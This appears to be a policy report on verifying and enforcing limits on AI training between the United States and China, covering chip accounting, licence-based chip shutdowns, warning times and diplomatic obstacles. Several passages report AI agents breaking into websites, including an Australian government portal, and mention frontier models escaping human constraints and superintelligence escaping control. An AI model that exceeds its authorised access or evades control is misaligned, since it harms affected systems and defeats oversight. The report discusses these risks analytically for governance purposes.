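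States can also make inspection easier by keeping ordinary AI data centres away from military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend. But an agreement that exempted military data centres from inspection would have a large gap, because a state could use one for a prohibited training run. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can itself concentrate information and power. Others would have reason to try to take control of a body that knew what every large data centre was doing.

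### What nuclear inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian nuclear programmes partly by bookkeeping. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how each facility lists its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors compare the lists with their own measurements and calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

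The same sum works for chips, and it is more exact because chips can be counted, whereas every measurement of plutonium has some error. If a data centre starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and retires 5,000, it should have 115,000. A count of 114,200 means that 800 are missing, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in 36 days. Krawec nevertheless rates such hardware lists as hard to introduce soon, because no international body has the authority to demand them. A shared database of public information about AI projects would be much easier to introduce, since independent researchers could start one without anyone's permission.

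The comparison between chips and nuclear material does not extend to models. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a state that gives up that plutonium no longer has it, but a state that hands over a model's weights may still have any number of copies. Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Chips used in a training run look the same as any others, so inspectors would have no similar visible evidence.

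Undeclared sites have been the weak point of nuclear inspection too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments responded in 1997 by agreeing on broader rights of access for inspectors, but each state can choose whether to accept them. An AI agreement would need such rights from the start.

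### What could happen to a violator

The mildest penalty is to stop supplying chips or withdraw shared benefits such as access to other members' models. This would hurt a country that imports its chips, but the chips it already had would keep working for years. It would hurt the United States only if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea took part.

Sanctions work slowly. In 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had done undeclared nuclear work. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear program in December 2006, and Iran did not accept strict limits on the program until 2015.

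Off-switches could act much faster. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip has a computing allowance and needs a new digital licence when the allowance runs out. Without one, the chip stops working or, in another version, slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed. The licensing circuits could be split into 10,000 small blocks across the chip and still use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. Several governments could share the keys, as Bostrom suggests for data centres. Foster plans to introduce a bill that would require licences for advanced chips in the United States, whereas the Chip Security Act would only require a way to locate them.

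The licensing technology needs years of development, and existing chips do not have it. The political objection is more serious, because whoever controls the licences can shut down other countries' hospitals and banks along with their AI laboratories. Requiring several governments to approve each licence would give each less power over the others, but a few could then block a licence for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

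If these measures failed, states could still threaten sabotage, as under mutual assured AI malfunction. An agreement would make that threat more believable because inspectors would provide evidence of violations.

### How much warning a violation would give

A government could break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using its data centres to train a prohibited model. The other governments would know at once, but would have only until the training finished to respond. The table assumes the whole site works on one model, at the speed used above.

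| Site | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, about the smallest site satellites reliably find | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| Huawei's Horinger site (equal to 81,000 H100s) | 3½ days | 36 days | 1 year |
| Colossus 2 in Tennessee (equal to about 1.2 million) | 6 hours | 2½ days | 25 days |

If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ operations, China would have less than a month to respond to a violation at Colossus 2, while the United States would have about a year to respond to one at Horinger. Either country could shorten the other's response time by combining several sites, and better algorithms would shorten both times.

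For comparison, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. Monthly checks would be too slow for a site like Colossus 2, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring. Sensors like Kimpson's could raise an alarm within seconds, but governments would then have to investigate it, convince one another that it was real and choose a response. In twenty-five days they could cut the power, withhold licences or restart a rival programme. Sanctions or a halt in chip deliveries would take far longer to have much effect, so they could deter a violation but not stop one.

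An agreement could give countries more time to respond to a violation by having inspectors seal or switch off chips that nobody needs for permitted work. Scher and colleagues say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them. They decided against proposing this because people would lose the AI services they already use. Countries have less time to respond if an agreement leaves more chips running for those services.

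A violation that needed no new training would give the least warning. If a government already had a model capable of doing AI research, it could move chips from customer service to research in an afternoon. The power sensors tested so far are meant to detect training, and their readings might be much the same for both uses.

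## What stands in the way of agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China have not agreed to limit any AI system, so inspectors have no agreement to check. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Since then, the two governments have promised to keep humans in charge of some military decisions, to continue talks, and to set up a channel for reporting accidents.

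### What the two governments have agreed so far

| Summit | What they agreed | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | A political statement with no means of checking it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Boards to manage trade and investment | Both boards started in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | One session in September and another planned for 27 November; no published rules for the channel |
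| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military decisions made with AI | An American official announced it; no written text |

Trump and Xi will meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

The Washington summit made the most progress on AI, but its terms are loose. The White House described the purpose of the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" as exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). That commits neither side to act on the risks. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's state news agency, Xinhua, wrote "artificial intelligence" in its own announcement, *Urgent* (2026).

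The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. Its first session took place during a round of economic consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. This puts AI on the agenda of two powerful officials, but the AI talks could end if the trade truce collapses. The truce expires on 10 January 2027.

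The purpose of the incident channel is unclear outside the two governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer at each end. By comparison, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was a teletype link that operators tested every hour.

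### Why the United States sees little reason to stop

Trump does not want to share what the United States knows while it is ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, CNA reports. Back in Washington he repeated his slogan that whoever wins the technology wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

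After meeting Xi in November, Trump called at least minimal safety measures a good thing. When asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. That confidence also makes him less willing to accept a limit, and Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

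Chatham House, a London research institute for international affairs, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through an international agreement, because it can regulate them at home whenever it likes. But American law does not bind Chinese developers. Bessent complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyber-attacks, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His answer was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Staying ahead would not stop a Chinese company from publishing such a model's weights. The United States would need China's cooperation to prevent that.

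The United States gave up a weapon in 1969, when President Nixon ended its biological weapons programme, one of the most advanced in the world. His advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and worried that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. An international ban followed in 1972. The worry about copying also applies to AI that helps people make pathogens or break into computers, since open-weight models could spread those abilities within months. But Nixon thought the country could do without biological weapons, whereas Trump regards AI as the prize itself. The precedent makes a joint limit on a few dangerous abilities conceivable, but gives little reason to expect a halt to frontier development.

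### Why China suspects that limits would hold it back

Trump said in September that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. Chinese observers are suspicious of American motives too. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want both countries to manage the risks together while it kept its technological advantage.

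An equal cap on training would prevent the leader from pulling away and the follower from catching up, so either country could object if it expected to do well without a cap. China would have a further objection, because the cap would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China for running the models that both already had.

American policy has added to the suspicion. The Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen. A bill now before Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied in December that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China" but said it did insist on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*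 (2026).

China's proposals focus on who takes part and who benefits. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, which would coordinate standards and help developing countries obtain AI but would not cap frontier training. At the November summit Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, was more specific. It drew on conversations with people involved in the talks and listed three aims for the November session: a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries.

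Some people in the Communist Party take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Qiushi publishes such warnings deliberately, but an essay doesn't commit the government to anything. China could share the fear and still refuse a limit that it thought would keep it permanently behind the United States.

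China's record on nuclear weapons suggests when it might accept a cap on AI training. It denounced the partial test ban of 1963 as a superpower trick and tested its first bomb the next year. It went on testing until July 1996, then signed a complete test ban that September, when it no longer needed the tests. It still refuses to negotiate limits on its arsenal alongside the United States and Russia, because their arsenals are far larger. If Beijing treats AI the same way, it will accept a cap only once its developers have caught up, or once further training brings them little. By then, the systems that the cap was meant to prevent might already exist.

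A weaker power can also accept inequality if it gets something in return. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. In exchange, they promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan also knew that America could outbuild it in an arms race. The agreement lasted for more than a decade, until Japanese leaders who resented the ratio gave notice in 1934 that Japan would leave the treaty.

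For China, the obvious compensation would be more chips, and the two governments have bargained over technology controls once before. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. Both sides then shelved the new measures under their trade truce. The deal worked because each side could hurt the other quickly. But it left the older chip controls in place, and removing those would give China the means to race if the agreement failed.

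So far, China has not used that leverage against the November rule. It extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other minerals a few days early, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but that it could still act.

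### Secrecy

The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. Any government would fear that a rival would do the same under an unverified limit on AI.

Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It offers no detailed evidence about Chinese policy, but the claim is plausible. The United States would have much the same difficulty, because American developers treat their training methods as trade secrets. Chatham House adds that the US government lacks the computing power, expertise and legal authority to examine these developers' models independently. It would therefore struggle to prove to China that the models comply with an agreement.

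Inspectors do not need the weights to enforce a cap on training, though. They can use chip counts, power readings and hashes, which reveal much less. China already admits foreign inspectors to some of its industrial sites. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have since visited its sites hundreds of times. Under the convention's "managed access" rules, a site may cover sensitive equipment or switch off computers during a challenge inspection if it makes every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. A frontier data centre matters far more to national power than most chemical plants, so China would probably demand tighter limits on what inspectors could see.

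Secretive governments have accepted inspections before when their leaders wanted an agreement badly enough. For decades the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory as spying. But under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the inspections because he wanted to end an arms race that his country could not afford. Neither Trump nor Xi has shown a similar wish to end the AI race. If they did, secrecy would still make inspections slower and narrower, but it probably would not prevent them.

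### Companies, officials and Congress

AI companies have commercial reasons to resist costly rules. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. But companies disagree about relations with China. Nvidia wants to sell chips there, which would ease one of Beijing's complaints, while Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and more safety regulation.

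Business opposition to a treaty can fade when the same rules apply to everyone. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fought restrictions for years. In 1986 it supported international limits, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following year. DuPont faced the prospect of American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors, and it expected to sell substitutes. AI developers also have reason to want common rules, because each fears losing ground if it slows down alone. But they have no substitute for a frontier model, so they would lose much more from a long pause.

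Companies that tried to slow down together without a treaty could break competition law. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict their output, and good intentions are no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

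Public statements are weak evidence of a conspiracy, since people can reach the same opinion separately. The suit could still discourage companies from discussing a pause in any detail. A treaty would remove most of the risk because the companies would be obeying a law, and American courts already let competitors lobby together for new laws. But companies would still face the risk before a treaty, when a voluntary pause could give governments time to negotiate. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2015 by exempting the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for talks about testing, but it would hardly protect an agreement to stop training.

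The American government is also divided. Bessent leads the AI talks, but Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department controls chip exports. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent complained publicly that the department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia sales. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that China does not know whom it can talk to. She thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. Differences within the administration have slowed a memorandum on preventing military accidents, according to The Korea Times.

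Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter chip controls, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. At least one Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to ban superintelligence, VOA reports. The new Congress could therefore be more open to limiting AI but also more hostile to the concessions that would bring China into an agreement.

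A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present, usually 67. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got 48 in 1999. A president can make a political agreement without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can abandon it, as Donald Trump did in 2018. Chinese negotiators therefore have good reason to doubt any American promise that depends on a president's friendship with Xi Jinping.

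### Different fears

The two governments agree most readily about accidents and criminals. The Straits Times lists attacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons and AI agents that get out of control as shared concerns. OpenAI provided an example of the last when it acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, points out that if agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American systems, neither government would have a clear way to convince the other that the break-in was unintentional.

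The United States and China disagree about political power. Officials in each country fear a world in which the other has the strongest AI, and no agreement can make both countries the leader. They also differ over what makes AI safe. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese regulators apply it to political content as well as accidents. A shared list of dangers that included threats to "social stability" could draw the United States into helping the Communist Party silence its critics.

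Cooperation on accidents alone has an awkward side effect. In the higher-risk version of the race example, a state that races alone has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster and can expect 10, less than the 40 it gets from mutual restraint. Suppose that shared safety methods halve every risk. A lone racer can then expect

0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (−200) = 55,

so breaking an agreement becomes attractive again. If both states would have raced anyway, each gains, because its expected result improves from −80 to −40. Since neither government is holding back now, sharing safety methods looks worthwhile, but it could weaken the motive for a later agreement to stop.

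In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons, and to tell each other at once about any incident that might lead to war. Neither had to give up weapons or change its view of communism. They signed their first limits on missiles eight months later, though those rested on years of separate negotiation. The United States and China could make a similar agreement about AI systems that act against their operators' instructions, which neither government wants, and leave out surveillance, censorship and the question of who leads in AI.

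### What the two governments could agree on now

Written rules for the incident channel are the most realistic next step, since both leaders have already endorsed the channel and neither would have to slow down. The Chinese commentary on the November session proposed agreeing on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. The United States and China both belong to a treaty that settles much of this for nuclear accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the treaty five months later. It requires a state to report any accident whose radiation could harm another country, along with the accident's time, location and likely cause.

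A government could conceal an AI incident more easily than a nuclear accident, because an AI incident leaves no radioactive cloud. It might also learn of an incident late, because private companies run the systems. An OpenAI agent breached the Australian portal in June 2026, but Australia's government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Each government would therefore need a law requiring companies to report incidents to it within hours.

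The two armed forces already have a similar channel. Under a 1998 maritime agreement, their officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they met in November 2026 and reviewed how well both sides had followed the rules that year. But China suspended these meetings in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese leaders have treated contact as a favour they can withdraw, so an AI channel could fail in the kind of crisis it was built for. Routine daily messages between technical staff would be somewhat harder to cut off than contact between ministers.

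Sharing test methods is also plausible. Bessent expected the November session to cover ways of evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side could describe how it tests its models for a tendency to deceive or escape, without revealing how the models work. Tests for skill in cyber-attacks or weapons design would be harder to share because a good test shows what an attacker needs to know.

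The governments could also put the November understanding on military AI in writing. Bessent did not say how much human involvement would be enough. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, and notes that China's account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems. The nuclear part would be easiest to agree on, since the 2024 statement already covers it. In Shenzhen the American, Chinese and Russian leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which could bring Russia into the same commitment.

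None of this would limit how powerful the systems become. Chatham House expects lasting rules on AI to emerge, if at all, only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl both led to agreements within a year, but neither ended the arms race or nuclear power. An AI crisis could also make the two governments more hostile, especially if each blamed the other. If it began with a superintelligence escaping control, there might be no time to negotiate. Preparation would make agreement more likely. Governments adopted the nuclear accident convention quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject in 1985, the year before Chernobyl. American and Chinese officials could likewise draft limits on training long before either president was willing to sign them.
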